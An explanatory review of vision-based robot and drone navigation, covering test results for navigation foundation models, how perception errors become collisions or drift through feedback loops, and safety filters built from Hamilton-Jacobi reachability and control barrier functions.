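Newer navigation networks learn from recordings of many different robots, most of them driven by people. Their developers call them visual navigation models or navigation foundation models. A typical one receives the last few camera images and a picture of the goal, and outputs one or more waypoints. GNM learned from 70 hours of data, and its successor ViNT from 80. NoMaD and NaviBridger generate paths by diffusion, which turns random numbers into a path in many small steps. CrossFormer can also control robot arms and drones.

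Guerrier, Soma and colleagues (2026), in *Can Vision Foundation Models Navigate?*, tested these five models without further training. Before each test, they drove the robot along the route and stored a chain of images for the model to follow. The places were new to the networks, but the robot had more help than LB-WayPtNav, which gets only the goal's coordinates. They report collisions for two of the five routes, where they used a tracked robot with no collision avoidance of its own. One route was a corridor less than 4 metres long that ended at a cardboard box, and the other was a 28-metre loop through an office. A run ended at the first collision.

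| Model | Collisions, corridor | Collisions, office loop | Arrivals reported by the model, office loop | Average distance left, office loop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GNM | 0 of 3 | 5 of 10 | 5 of 10 | 9.5 m |
| ViNT | 0 of 3 | 1 of 10 | 9 of 10 | 3.5 m |
| NoMaD | 3 of 3 | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 7.2 m |
| NaviBridger | 2 of 3 | 9 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 17.2 m |
| CrossFormer | 3 of 3 | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |

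A model's arrival signal was a poor guide to its position. In a snowy car park, ViNT and NoMaD signalled arrival in all three of their runs with an average of about 10 metres of the 19-metre route left. GNM, the simplest of the five models, stopped about 1 metre from the goal. These samples are small, and three runs without a collision are compatible with a true collision rate of up to 71%. The office-loop results are still enough to distinguish ViNT from NaviBridger. Guerrier and colleagues suspect that the training recordings contain too few collisions and recoveries for the networks to learn what an obstacle's shape means for the robot. This is plausible, because people recording training data mostly drive the robots well.

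Unfamiliar objects make performance worse. In *CARE*, Kim, Sim and colleagues (2025) put ten plastic boxes into an area of 3.5 by 2.8 metres and let NoMaD explore it 20 times on each of three kinds of robot. The average distance travelled before the first collision was between 1.4 and 2.9 metres, depending on the robot. Kim and colleagues then added a correction without retraining NoMaD. A second network estimates depth from the same colour image, and the correction shifts the planned path away from nearby obstacles, more strongly the closer they are. If the new path requires a sharp turn, the robot turns on the spot before driving on. The average distance rose to between 4.6 and 21.7 metres. The gain was largest on the robot with the camera set-up used to develop NoMaD, and Kim and colleagues link the differences to how well depth estimation works with each camera.

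A robot can have a high success rate and still get in people's way. *Narrate2Nav* (2025) reports results for older models in four real settings with people, and counts a collision whenever a person has to give way to the robot. In one setting, ViNT reached the goal in all 10 runs, but a person had to give way in 7 of them. Averaged over the four settings, ViNT succeeded in 57.5% of its runs and had a collision in 52.5%. These averages exclude a fifth setting, a crowd, because every model did badly there.

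### Fast flight

Learned systems can now fly drones through new places at speeds around 7 metres per second. At that speed, a drone covers 70 centimetres in a tenth of a second, so detecting an obstacle late is a much bigger problem than it is on a TurtleBot. The drone in *High-Speed Vision-Based Flight in Clutter with Safety-Shielded Reinforcement Learning* (2026) learned by trial and error, with a safety mechanism added. It flew more than 35 metres through a forest at an average of 7 metres per second. Indoors, it made 10 flights at each speed in each layout, and every flight in the two easier layouts succeeded. It had trained only among stationary obstacles, and in simulation with many moving ones it succeeded in 64 of 100 flights. In a much easier real-world test, it avoided a single object moving at 0.5 metres per second in all 10 flights.

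A drone can also fly sideways into space its camera does not cover, which *ClearNav* (Azad, Huang and Li, 2026) identifies as a cause of collisions in clutter. The training encourages the drone to point where it is going and avoid large sideways movements, and it penalises speed near obstacles. In 18 simulated scenarios kept out of the training, with 2,304 flights per policy at up to 5 metres per second, the success rate was 6.8 percentage points higher than that of the previous state of the art, and the collision rate was 65% lower. If every avoided collision became a success, the collision rate fell from roughly 10% to under 4%. The improvement was statistically significant among stationary obstacles but not among moving ones.

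Most real flight tests are much smaller. *AsterNav* (2026) reports that 43 of 45 flights in darkness were collision-free. That count leaves out the five fastest flights, which had a top speed of 3.5 metres per second, because there were so few. In *Deep Learning-based Robust Autonomous Navigation of Aerial Robots in Dense Forests* (2025), 12 of 15 flights at a target speed of 1 metre per second reached the goal in the hardest forest, where thin obstacles were difficult to see.

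*Field evaluation and optimization of a lightweight autonomous lidar-based UAV system* (2025) offers a rough comparison with a drone that maps using a laser scanner (LiDAR). The original version of that drone completed 6 of 15 flights through a difficult forest at the same target speed. It hit small branches 22 times, but only four of those hits ended a flight. The two papers rate the difficulty of their forests separately, and 15 flights each are too few to establish that learning made the difference.

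A robot that has learned to avoid obstacles is still limited by what its sensor can detect. The drone in *OmniRisk* (2026) dodged objects that people threw at it in an indoor hall and an outdoor field, both new to it, at closing speeds of up to 15 metres per second. It did worst against a foam basketball, which reflects weakly, so the sensing system confirmed it late and sometimes lost track of it. The drone avoided the ball in 86% of 50 trials indoors and 82% outdoors. The paper attributes these successes partly to the extra distance that the drone had learned to keep from a threat. LB-WayPtNav's expert similarly keeps 30 centimetres from a desk.

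### Modular and end-to-end designs compared

The strongest evidence for modular designs in real unfamiliar buildings is still the comparison by Gervet and colleagues, in which the modular robot succeeded 90% of the time and the end-to-end policy 23%. Their tests of networks that label the objects in an image help explain the gap. On a scale from 0 to 1, a network trained on real photographs scored 0.50 on real images and 0.35 on simulated ones. A network trained in simulation scored 0.45 on simulated images and 0.10 on real ones. An end-to-end policy acts on many images in a row, so such errors can accumulate over a run.

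However, the two robots differed in the source of their training images as well as in design, so the comparison partly measures the effect of that source. The modular robot's only network for camera images was trained on real photographs. The end-to-end policy also used a labelling network trained on real images, but it learned to respond to colour images in simulation. Gervet and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test an end-to-end policy that receives labelled images instead of colour ones. In the study by Bansal and colleagues, the end-to-end policy's success rate fell only from 58% to 50% on the real robot, a change well within the uncertainty of 20 runs.

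*Learning to Navigate Using Mid-Level Visual Priors* (2019) also suggests that the source of the visual skills matters. The study trained policies in up to 72 scanned buildings and tested them in 14 others, all in simulation. Policies that learned from raw pixels did little better in the new buildings than a blind agent, which always received the same picture. Policies did much better when they received the output of vision networks already trained for tasks such as estimating depth or recognising objects. No single output was best for every task. Depth worked well for exploration but not for finding a target, while the reverse was true of object recognition. A designer who fixes one interface between perception and control therefore risks discarding information that another task needs.

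End-to-end policies avoid that choice. According to the survey *Semantic Mapping in Indoor Embodied AI* (2025), they are simple to train and deploy and are optimised directly for the task, but they often generalise poorly to new situations. They can have an advantage when later steps depend on earlier ones. In *Task-oriented Sequential Grounding and Navigation in 3D Scenes* (2024), a robot has to visit a series of objects by following instructions that refer back to each other. The modular robot was better at single steps, but the end-to-end policy completed 7.7% of the whole sequences, compared with 3.8% for the modular robot. The paper attributes this to the policy's internal memory, which retains earlier targets, whereas the modular robot cannot pass them on to later steps. Both rates are very low, and the policy had extra training on this task.

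In simulated competitions, however, modular systems did better than end-to-end ones on complicated tasks. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022) reports that the best end-to-end entries came close to the best modular ones on short tasks, with 73% against 78% when robots had to find the source of a sound. The gap was wider when robots had to move objects out of their way or rearrange a room.

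Another argument for end-to-end learning is that modular systems often need new calibration, tuning or even training data when the sensor or the size of the robot changes (Dezons, Picard and colleagues, *Multimodal embodiment-aware navigation transformer*, 2026). Models trained on many robots cope better with such changes, but they do not explicitly account for the robot's dimensions, and camera-only models can degrade badly in a different environment.

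ViLiNT, a system by Dezons and colleagues, combines elements of both designs. Its network receives camera images, a laser scan, the goal and the robot's width and length, and generates several candidate paths. A second part of the network estimates how much free space each path leaves relative to the robot's size. When obstacles are near, ViLiNT chooses the path with the most room, and a controller specific to the robot follows it. In three simulated environments, its success rate was on average 166% higher than NoMaD's. NoMaD has no laser scanner, so the comparison does not separate the effect of the network's design from that of measuring distances.

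## How a perception error becomes a wrong movement

Perception errors commonly cause wrong movements in four ways, which success rates in new buildings don't reveal. A perception module can be wrong by a constant amount, its error can grow as the vehicle moves away from familiar states, it can miss an obstacle or report one that does not exist, or its output can arrive late or flicker. Feedback smooths out a fast flicker almost completely, but it does not correct a constant error and can make a growing error worse.

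### A constant error on a runway

TaxiNet is a neural network that estimates the position of a simulated aircraft on a runway so that a simple controller can keep it on the centreline. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, describe the set-up. A Cessna 208B taxis at 5 metres per second with a camera on its right wing. From each image, the network estimates the distance p from the centreline in metres and the heading error θ in degrees (both positive to the right in what follows). The controller sets a steering angle of −0.74p − 0.44θ degrees. The front and back wheels are 5 metres apart, so at this speed the turn rate in radians per second is simply the tangent of the steering angle:

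u = tan(−0.74p − 0.44θ)

*Enhancing Safety and Robustness of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (Chakraborty, Gupta and Bansal, 2024) models the aircraft as a Dubins car with constant speed. Its distance p from the centreline changes at a rate of 5 sin θ, and its heading θ changes at the rate u. An aircraft that is 5 metres to the right of the centreline and parallel to it gets a steering angle of −3.7 degrees and turns left at about 3.7 degrees per second. As it turns, the heading term reduces the steering, so the aircraft approaches the centreline without overshooting it.

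Suppose that every estimate of p is too high by b. The aircraft can settle only when it is parallel to the centreline and no longer turning, so θ and u must both be zero. The controller uses p + b, so with θ at zero, u is zero when p = −b. If the network's estimate is 2 metres too far to the right, for example, the aircraft settles 2 metres to the left of the centreline. An aircraft that starts on the centreline reaches 95% of that offset in about 15 seconds, or 75 metres of runway.

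A constant error of c degrees in the heading also pushes the aircraft sideways. It settles where 0.74p + 0.44c = 0, which gives

p = −0.59c

Chakraborty and Bansal (2022), in *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis*, count the aircraft as off the runway when it is 10 metres from the centreline. A heading error of about 17 degrees is enough to take it that far. Boeing, which supplied a version of TaxiNet for *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* (2020), set a stricter requirement of 1.5 metres.

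| Constant error | Final distance from the centreline | Within 1.5 m | Within 10 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m in position | 1 m | Yes | Yes |
| 3 degrees in heading | 1.8 m | No | Yes |
| 10 degrees in heading | 5.9 m | No | Yes |
| 17 degrees in heading | 10.1 m | No | No |

A dynamics model could expose the heading error. If the network estimates a heading of 10 degrees to the right, the model predicts that the estimated position will move right at 0.87 metres per second, but that position stays constant once the aircraft has settled. TaxiNet's controller does not compare the two. The model cannot expose a constant position error, because the estimated position still changes as the model predicts. Detecting that error requires a second source of position, such as a satellite receiver.

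Real errors are rarely constant. Chakraborty and Bansal found unusually large errors when the aircraft was near the edge of the runway and pointed away from the centreline, where little of the runway is visible in the images. A small error that takes the aircraft towards the edge can therefore lead to a larger one.

### An error that grows away from the training data

In *Robust Guarantees for Perception-Based Control*, Dean, Matni and colleagues (2019) worked out when this kind of growth stops and when it continues unchecked. Their argument uses the largest perception error E during a run and the largest distance D between the vehicle's state and the nearest state in the training data.

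Suppose that the error is at most e₀ at the training points and grows by at most S metres for each metre of distance from them. Then

E ≤ e₀ + S·D

The controller reacts to the wrong estimate and moves the vehicle off its path. The gain G is the largest deviation, in metres, that an error of up to 1 metre can cause. If the path itself runs through the training data and nothing else disturbs the vehicle, then

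D ≤ G·E

Putting the second inequality into the first gives E ≤ e₀ + SG·E. If SG is less than 1, this rearranges to

E ≤ e₀ / (1 − SG)

For an error of 10 centimetres at the training points (e₀ = 0.1) and a growth of 20 centimetres per metre (S = 0.2), the result depends heavily on the controller:

| G | SG | Largest error | Largest deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.17 m | 0.33 m |
| 4 | 0.8 | 0.5 m | 2 m |
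| 5 | 1 | No bound | No bound |

At G = 4, the first error of 10 centimetres causes a deviation of 40 centimetres. That deviation adds 8 centimetres to the error, which causes another 32 centimetres of deviation. Each addition to the error is 0.8 times the previous one, so the total error levels off at 50 centimetres. At G = 5, every round adds another 10 centimetres, so the error grows without limit.

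In TaxiNet, a position error of 1 metre moves the aircraft by 1 metre, so G is about 1. When S also reaches 1, SG is about 1 and the bound disappears. The error then grows by 1 metre for each metre the aircraft is from the centreline, which can mean that the network reports "on the centreline" wherever the aircraft is. In that case the controller receives no offset to correct.

In practice the vehicle would leave the training data to some extent even with perfect perception. Let N be the largest distance it would reach in that case. Disturbances such as wind contribute to N, and so does a planned path that runs some way from the data. Dean and colleagues also treat each jump from one waypoint to the next as a disturbance, so widely spaced waypoints increase N. The second inequality becomes D ≤ N + G·E, and the bound becomes

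E ≤ (e₀ + S·N) / (1 − SG)

If disturbances account for 20 centimetres and the path lies 30 centimetres from the data, N is 0.5 metres. With G = 2, the largest error doubles from 0.17 to 0.33 metres and the largest deviation rises to 1.17 metres. (The printed theorem omits the S in front of N, but the proof requires it.)

The full theorem includes one more limit. The value of S is only known within some radius r of the training points, so the vehicle has to stay inside that radius. Dean and colleagues prove that it does, and that the bound on the error holds, if

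G ≤ (1 − N/r) / (S + e₀/r)

With r = 1 metre and N = 0, the gain can be at most 3.3. The controller with G = 4 no longer qualifies, because its 2-metre deviation would take the vehicle to places where nobody has measured how fast the error grows. With N = 0.5 the limit falls to 1.7, and even G = 2 is too high.

Engineers can use this limit to design the controller by looking for the best-performing one among those whose gain is low enough. The low gain makes tracking less accurate, because a controller that reacts weakly to perception errors also reacts weakly to correct readings. Better perception, with a smaller e₀ or S, allows a more responsive controller.

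The theorem assumes that the vehicle's dynamics are linear and known, which excludes the Dubins car unless the engineers approximate it. It also assumes a fixed relation between state and image, so that the same position always produces the same view. To measure S, the engineers have to record true positions at many points around each training point. The steepest growth in this sample may be lower than the true maximum, so Dean and colleagues add a margin that shrinks as the sample becomes denser.

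The fixed-view assumption is the most restrictive one for a robot in an unfamiliar building. The theorem covers new positions near a known route, but a different building produces different images at every position, so a value of S from the old building does not apply to them.

This worst-case bound would be too cautious for some errors. If TaxiNet exaggerated the aircraft's offset, the error would also grow with distance, but the aircraft would only steer back more strongly. Dean and colleagues show that the limit on SG is still necessary in general by constructing, for a class of systems, an error with slope S that makes the loop unstable as soon as SG reaches 1.

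One study tested controllers with a limited gain, using dashboard images from CARLA, a driving simulator. One perception module was a small neural network trained on about 30,000 images from around the planned course. Another estimated the vehicle's position by comparing each new image with about 200 stored images. Across 200 simulated runs, these controllers kept the vehicle close to the training data. Two standard designs without the gain limit drove it away from the data until perception failed.

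This is good evidence for the mechanism, since the controllers differed while the images and the course were the same. It is weaker evidence about cars, because the simulated vehicle was a point mass that could accelerate in any direction without steering, and the test used the course where the training data had been collected. Dean and colleagues report the median tracking error, but not how often each controller failed.

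### Closed-loop distribution shift

The growth of an error with deviation is an example of closed-loop distribution shift, which the vehicle's own actions cause. Tests on recorded images cannot reveal it, because the recordings contain only views from the path driven at the time. Even improving the controller can cause such a shift because, as Dean and colleagues point out, data collected with one controller differ from the observations that a new controller will produce.

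The same problem is well known in imitation learning, in which a policy learns to copy an expert's demonstrations. The policy trains on states the expert visited. In use, a small mistake takes the robot to a state the expert would rarely have reached, where the policy is less reliable and makes a larger mistake. *Revisiting Open-Loop Execution in Robotics* (2026) calls the result "compounding errors". According to *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025), the problem has been documented since work by Pomerleau in 1988.

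Errors can compound much faster when actions are continuous than when they are discrete. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) considers a policy trained to imitate an expert, and compares its error on the expert's own states with its error when it is in control for H steps. If the actions are discrete, such as chess moves, the second error exceeds the first by at most a polynomial factor in H. For continuous actions, such as steering angles, the paper constructs tasks in which the second error grows in proportion to 1.05^H, up to a ceiling. That is a factor of about 130 after 100 steps and about 17,000 after 200.

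A policy can often match a discrete action exactly, but a continuous action such as a steering angle will almost always be slightly off, however much data the policy has learned from, and the error can compound.

An imitation policy's errors can grow exponentially even in systems where the effect of a single push dies away quickly. In one simulation by Simchowitz and colleagues, a standard imitation policy ended up further from the expert's path than a system with no control input. Their theorem concerns specially constructed tasks and smooth policies without memory, so it does not imply exponential growth for every robot, but it does show that a stable vehicle and a low training error do not rule it out.

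The theorem assumes that the learner does not know the dynamics. Simchowitz and colleagues note that a learner that did know them could restrict itself to policies that keep the system stable, and its errors would then not compound in this way. This supports letting a model-based controller handle the motion, as LB-WayPtNav does. But the learner in their setting observes the exact state, so their remark does not cover mistakes in reading an image. The CARLA tests showed that a controller with a correct dynamics model can still drive the vehicle into places where perception fails.

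Another remedy is to train the policy on the states its own mistakes lead to. The best-known method is DAgger (dataset aggregation). The robot drives with the current policy, an expert supplies the correct action for each state it reaches, and the policy is retrained on the enlarged dataset. The cycle then repeats. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010) reports that DAgger outperformed earlier methods at steering a car in a racing game and at playing Super Mario Bros. Lin and colleagues collected data for their drone on a similar schedule.

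DAgger works best in simulation, where collisions do no damage and a program with a full map can serve as the expert. On a real robot, DAgger requires letting the policy make mistakes, which can cause damaging collisions.

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain imitation can be enough if the demonstrations are spread out enough around the expert's path. A third option is to carry out several actions for each decision, so that errors can compound over fewer decisions. LB-WayPtNav similarly needs only 20 waypoints for a 30-second drive, but this makes it slower to react to anything new in the image.

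### Why average accuracy is not enough

Developers usually judge a perception module by its average error on test images. *Certainty Equivalent Perception-Based Control* (Dean and Recht, 2020) gives an example in which the vehicle is lost even though this average is zero.

The vehicle in the example is unstable, as a hovering drone can be, so it drifts away unless the controller acts. Suppose that its distance x from the origin grows by half at every step:

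next x = 1.5x + u

The controller sets u to the target position minus 1.5 times the estimated position. With a correct estimate, the vehicle reaches its target in one step. The estimate is correct everywhere within 5 metres of the origin, except at exactly 2 metres, where it is 0. It is also 0 at 5 metres and beyond, where there are no training data.

Let the targets be 2, 2, 0 and 0 metres, all well inside the familiar range. The vehicle starts at 0 and correctly moves to 2. At 2 metres the estimate is 0, so the controller does not counteract the drift, and the vehicle moves to 1.5 × 2 + 2 = 5 metres. Perception is wrong at every step from then on, so the vehicle drifts to 7.5 metres, then to 11.25, and never returns.

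A single point has no length, so it adds nothing to the average error over the 10-metre range, and a random test would almost certainly miss it. A real vehicle would hardly ever be at exactly 2 metres, but a narrow band of positions with a bad estimate would have the same effect and barely change the average.

A guarantee therefore needs a pointwise bound, which limits the error at every state the vehicle can reach. This takes far more data. If training points must be 10 centimetres apart over a range of 10 metres, a line needs about 100 points and a square floor needs 10,000. If the image also depends on the vehicle's heading, sampling 100 headings at each position brings the total to a million. For a drone that can move and rotate freely, the image depends on six numbers, and sampling 100 values of each requires a trillion points.

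Dean and Recht prove a bound for one particular method, which estimates the position as a weighted average of the positions at which similar training images were taken. Let m be the number of state variables that affect the image and T the number of training images. Apart from a slowly growing logarithmic factor, the bound on the extra cost of imperfect perception shrinks in proportion to

(1/T)^(1/(m + 4))

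Halving it takes 2^(m + 4) times as many images, which is 32 times as many for m = 1, 128 times for m = 3, and 1,024 times for m = 6. A neural network may need far less data to perform well in practice because it can use regularities in the images, but good performance on most images does not bound the error at every state.

In their simulated tests, a drone with a downward-facing camera collected 2,000 images while flying circles with radii between 35 and 45 metres. It then followed an ellipse with half-widths of 38 and 40 metres well. When they reduced the shorter half-width to 32 metres, the ellipse's narrowest points lay only 3 metres outside the ring those images covered. The errors grew there until the drone left the ring altogether and lost stability.

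In a second test, a car followed a path that lay entirely within the ring of positions in its training data. It failed because the image depended on heading as well as position, and the data contained too few headings at each position. A mapping program that added new images during the drive completed the same course without trouble. It depended less on the original data, although walls and other objects that blocked the view still caused large errors.

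Another program in these tests compared each image with a fixed database. Its errors were very small at many positions but large wherever it matched an image wrongly, so its median error would make it look safer than it is.

### Missed and invented obstacles

The bound by Dean and colleagues assumes that the error changes gradually as the vehicle moves. A missed obstacle does not fit this assumption, because the perception module either detects a chair or misses it, and the map changes abruptly between the two cases.

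A bias makes the controller steer the vehicle off a good path, whereas when perception misses an obstacle, the controller accurately follows a path that leads into it. Chakraborty and Bansal examined an indoor robot with a waypoint network and a spline planner like those of LB-WayPtNav. At one location, the network treated a glass door with a low wooden frame as open space, apparently because the floor was visible through the glass. At another, it placed the waypoint inside a wall. When they recoloured the wall to match another, the waypoint moved to the open floor.

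A vehicle can still avoid an obstacle that its perception module misses in one image if the module detects it in a later one, while the vehicle is further away than its stopping distance or has room to turn. The TurtleBot travels up to 90 centimetres between two images. At that maximum, a chair missed at 2 metres appears in only two more images, at 1.1 metres and at 20 centimetres. Later images help little if the failure has a lasting cause, as it did for the black tyres in the mapping tests.

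A false obstacle can cause worse problems than a detour. A car that brakes hard for an object that is not there may be hit from behind. A vehicle that cannot stop, like the one in the example by Bajcsy and colleagues, may turn away from the false obstacle and towards a real one. In a narrow passage, a false obstacle can also leave the planner with no path.

Perception can also misidentify what the vehicle is supposed to follow. Chakraborty and Bansal found that TaxiNet sometimes mistook a marking at the side of the runway for the centreline, and the controller then steered the aircraft off the runway. The bias calculation explains why the controller does not correct the error. If the network measures from a marking 8 metres to the right of the centreline, every estimate of p is 8 metres too low, so the controller steers the aircraft to the marking and keeps it there.

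### Late and flickering output

The vehicle keeps moving while it processes an image. With a delay of 0.2 seconds, the position estimate is 12 centimetres out of date for a TurtleBot at full speed and 1.4 metres out of date for a drone at 7 metres per second. If the controller knows the age of the estimate, it can use the dynamics model and its own recent commands to calculate where the vehicle is now, but this calculation cannot account for a person who has stepped into view since the image was taken.

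Delay can also make a stable controller unstable. For small angles, the TaxiNet equations become

p′ = 0.087θ

θ′ = −0.74p − 0.44θ

With a delay of τ seconds, the controller uses the values of p and θ from τ seconds ago, so the aircraft keeps turning towards the centreline after it should have straightened out. It crosses the line and later overshoots again from the other side. If the delay is short, these swings shrink. At a delay of about 2.7 seconds, they stay the same width and repeat every 14 seconds. With longer delays, they grow until the aircraft leaves the runway or the small-angle equations no longer apply.

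At 10 metres per second, the limit is about 1.4 seconds. In both cases the aircraft travels about 14 metres during the delay, because its path for a given steering angle depends on the distance it covers, not the time it takes. Both limits are far longer than a network normally needs to process an image, but the limit is much shorter for a faster vehicle or a more responsive controller.

Flicker means the output jumps between values from image to image. In a position estimate, this can be harmless. Suppose TaxiNet's estimate of p is alternately 5 metres too high and 5 metres too low, switching every half second. The aircraft turns slightly one way and then the other, and the equations give a sideways movement of only about 1 centimetre. A constant error of the same size would move it by 5 metres.

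When an estimate flickers in only one direction, the errors do not cancel out. If the estimate is correct half the time and 10 metres too large the other half, the aircraft responds to the average and settles about 5 metres to the left of where it should be.

Perception may also recover too late to correct the robot's path. In the failed drone test by Dean and Recht, perception briefly worked again after the drone had left the region covered by the training data. By then the drone was far from its path, and a few correct readings were not enough to bring it back before perception failed again.

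Flicker is more dangerous when the output is a detected obstacle or a decision. A robot without memory may choose to pass a pillar on the left after one image and on the right after the next. If it keeps switching, the turns cancel out and it continues roughly towards the pillar.

Programs that track moving objects need several consistent detections to estimate where an object is heading. If detections keep dropping out, the estimate comes late, as it did for the foam basketball in the OmniRisk tests. The estimate can also come late if the software discards an object's earlier positions whenever its label changes, as happened in the fatal crash of an Uber test car in 2018.

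### Speed and clearance

The danger of a perception error depends on the robot's speed and its clearance from obstacles, as well as on the size of the error. Chakraborty and colleagues note that an error with no consequences for a stationary robot can be catastrophic for a fast drone. Suppose that a perception module reports an obstacle 0.2 seconds late and the planned path leaves 30 centimetres to spare. A TurtleBot that travels 12 centimetres in that time stays clear. A drone flying at 7 metres per second travels 1.4 metres and hits the obstacle. With 2 metres to spare, the drone would also stay clear.

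Speed matters less when the perception error is a constant bias. With the same steering law, TaxiNet's aircraft settles at the same distance from the centreline at 5 and at 10 metres per second. At the higher speed it gets there in half the time, which leaves less time for anyone to notice. Whether the bias causes an accident depends on the clearance. A heading error of 3 degrees leaves the aircraft more than 8 metres from the 10-metre limit, but would be enough to cause an accident on a taxiway with only 1.5 metres of room on each side.

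In the tests by Chakraborty and Bansal, perception errors were often largest where there was least room. TaxiNet did badly near the edge of the runway. The indoor robot needed especially precise waypoints close to furniture, but its waypoints were less reliable there, where a table or chair filled much of the image and hid the free floor. When the robot started farther from a group of chairs, the network produced a better waypoint and the robot reached its goal. A fixed safety margin based on errors measured in the middle of a room would therefore be too small beside the furniture.

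## A safety envelope computed from the dynamics model

A moving robot needs enough clearance to stop before it reaches an obstacle. The simplest safety envelope therefore allows a speed only if the robot could come to rest inside space it knows to be free. Suppose that the robot drives at speed v, takes up to τ seconds to respond to something new and then brakes at a constant rate a. It needs

distance = vτ + v²/(2a)

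The first term is the distance the robot covers before the brakes act. The second is the braking distance, v²/(2a), because braking takes v/a seconds at an average speed of v/2. At the TurtleBot's top speed of 0.6 metres per second, with braking at 0.4 metres per second squared, the braking distance is 45 centimetres. A robot that responds only when it receives a new image, every 1.5 seconds in LB-WayPtNav, can travel 90 centimetres before braking, so it needs 1.35 metres in total to stop. With a new image every 0.25 seconds, it needs 0.60 metres.

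The same formula gives a speed limit for a robot that knows the floor ahead is free for a distance D:

v = √(a²τ² + 2aD) − aτ

With 1 metre of free floor, the speed limit is 0.48 metres per second if the free distance is checked every 1.5 seconds. If it is checked every 0.25 seconds, the robot can drive at full speed. A separate check can run at this faster rate while the navigation network keeps placing a waypoint every 1.5 seconds.

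The stopping rule does not account for steering around an obstacle, and it does not work for a vehicle that cannot stop, such as the example car, whose speed never drops below 0.1 metres per second. Derajić (2026) also points out in *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* that the rule makes a planner end every plan almost at a standstill. A more general method has to determine, for each state, whether any sequence of commands avoids a collision.

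### Stopping distance as a value function

Derajić introduces this method with a robot that drives straight towards a wall. Its state consists of the distance p to the wall and the speed v towards it. If the robot brakes as hard as it can, the closest it will come to the wall is

V = p − v²/(2a)

At 0.6 metres per second and 60 centimetres from the wall, V is 0.15, so the robot can stop with 15 centimetres to spare. At 45 centimetres V is zero. At 30 centimetres it is −0.15, so the robot has not touched anything yet, but no command can prevent the collision. A check of the present distance alone would classify that state as safe.

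V doesn't include a reaction time because the theory assumes that the controller knows the state at every moment. A real controller with a delay of τ has to intervene earlier by about vτ.

### Hamilton-Jacobi reachability

Hamilton-Jacobi reachability computes such a V for any arrangement of obstacles and any dynamics model. It starts with the signed distance l(z) from the state z to the unsafe region, which is positive in free space, zero at the edge of an obstacle and negative inside it. The smallest value of l during a motion is the closest approach. The controller chooses inputs to maximize this value, and the disturbance acts to minimize it. The value function V(z, t) is the smallest value of l that results from this game when it starts in state z at time t and ends at time T.

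The states where V is zero or negative form the backward reachable set. From these states, some disturbance within the allowed limits can cause a collision even if the controller chooses the best inputs. All other states form the safe set. For example, if a disturbance can reduce the TurtleBot's braking from 0.4 to 0.3 metres per second squared, the braking distance grows from 45 to 60 centimetres and the safe set shrinks.

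In this game, the disturbance can react to the controller's current input but not to later ones. Wind and friction do not react this way, so the assumption is cautious.

Calculating every possible motion would take forever. The method instead solves an equation that V has to satisfy at every state:

min{ ∂V/∂t + H(z, ∇V), l(z) − V(z, t) } = 0, with V(z, T) = l(z)

H(z, ∇V) = max over u, min over d, of ∇V · f(z, u, d)

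The gradient ∇V describes how V changes when each state variable changes slightly, and the dynamics model f gives the rates at which those variables change. Their dot product is the rate at which V changes as the vehicle moves. The Hamiltonian H is that rate under the best control input and the worst disturbance. The term ∂V/∂t accounts for the time remaining, since a longer horizon leaves more opportunities for a collision.

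The term l − V keeps V from exceeding the present distance, because the closest approach includes the present moment. The minimum of the two parts is zero, so at least one of them is zero at every state. If the closest approach is still to come, V is smaller than l and the first part is zero. If the vehicle is already as close as it will get, V equals l. The condition at time T sets the closest approach equal to the present distance, because no time is left.

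The wall example satisfies this equation. Over a long horizon, ∂V/∂t is zero. If u is the braking rate, V changes at the rate

−v + vu/a

Under full braking (u = a), V stays constant, which is the best the controller can do. If the robot brakes half as hard at 0.6 metres per second, V falls at 30 centimetres per second.

For the car in the example by Bajcsy and colleagues, whose state is its position and heading φ, the Hamiltonian works out as

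H = max over v of v(Vₓ cos φ + Vᵧ sin φ) + |V_φ| − 0.1(|Vₓ| + |Vᵧ|)

where Vₓ, Vᵧ and V_φ are the three parts of the gradient. The controller drives at 1 metre per second if moving forward raises V and at 0.1 if it lowers V. It also turns at its full rate of 1 radian per second towards headings with a higher value. The disturbance pushes the car the wrong way at 0.1 metres per second along each axis.

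A computer solves the equation on a grid of states. It first sets V to l at every grid point. For each step backwards in time, it adds H times the length of the step to V and caps the result at l. It repeats this until the values stop changing. The safe set then holds for all future time, not only until T. Chakraborty and Bansal used the same kind of computation to search for perception failures.

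The method's main weakness is that its grid grows exponentially with the number of variables. With 50 points per variable, a three-variable car needs 125,000 points, but a ten-variable drone needs nearly 10¹⁷. In *Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability*, Herbert, Choi and colleagues (2021) estimated 0.001 seconds per point, or about 3 million years in total. They made the computation feasible by splitting the drone's equations into two groups of four variables and one of two. Updating the safe set for a new wind estimate then took 3.1 hours. Starting from the previous solution and refining a coarse grid reduced this to about 2 minutes. The split works only because the model is limited to near-hover flight, where the drone's movements along the three axes do not affect each other.

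### Two ways to build the filter

The simplest safety filter passes on the planner's command while V is positive. At the edge of the safe set, it switches to the control input that achieves the maximum in H, which steers the vehicle back towards higher values of V. The filter doesn't depend on how the planner works, so it can protect a robot controlled by a neural network, a conventional planner or a human driver.

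A switch intervenes abruptly. In the wall example, it does nothing until the robot is 45 centimetres away and then brakes as hard as possible. A control barrier function allows a more gradual intervention. It is a function h of the state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The basic condition is that every state in the set has at least one permitted control input u with

∇h · f(z, u) ≥ −γh(z)

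The left side is the rate at which h changes, and γ is a positive number that the engineer chooses. The condition allows h to fall quickly far from the edge, where h is large, but does not allow it to fall at the edge. Under this condition, h decays no faster than in proportion to e^(−γt), so it never becomes negative. At each moment, the filter chooses the command closest to the planner's that satisfies the condition. For most robot models, this is a small optimisation problem that a computer can solve many times per second.

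The value function from the wall example can serve as h. With γ = 1 per second, a robot at 0.6 metres per second has to brake at a rate of at least (0.6 − h)/1.5:

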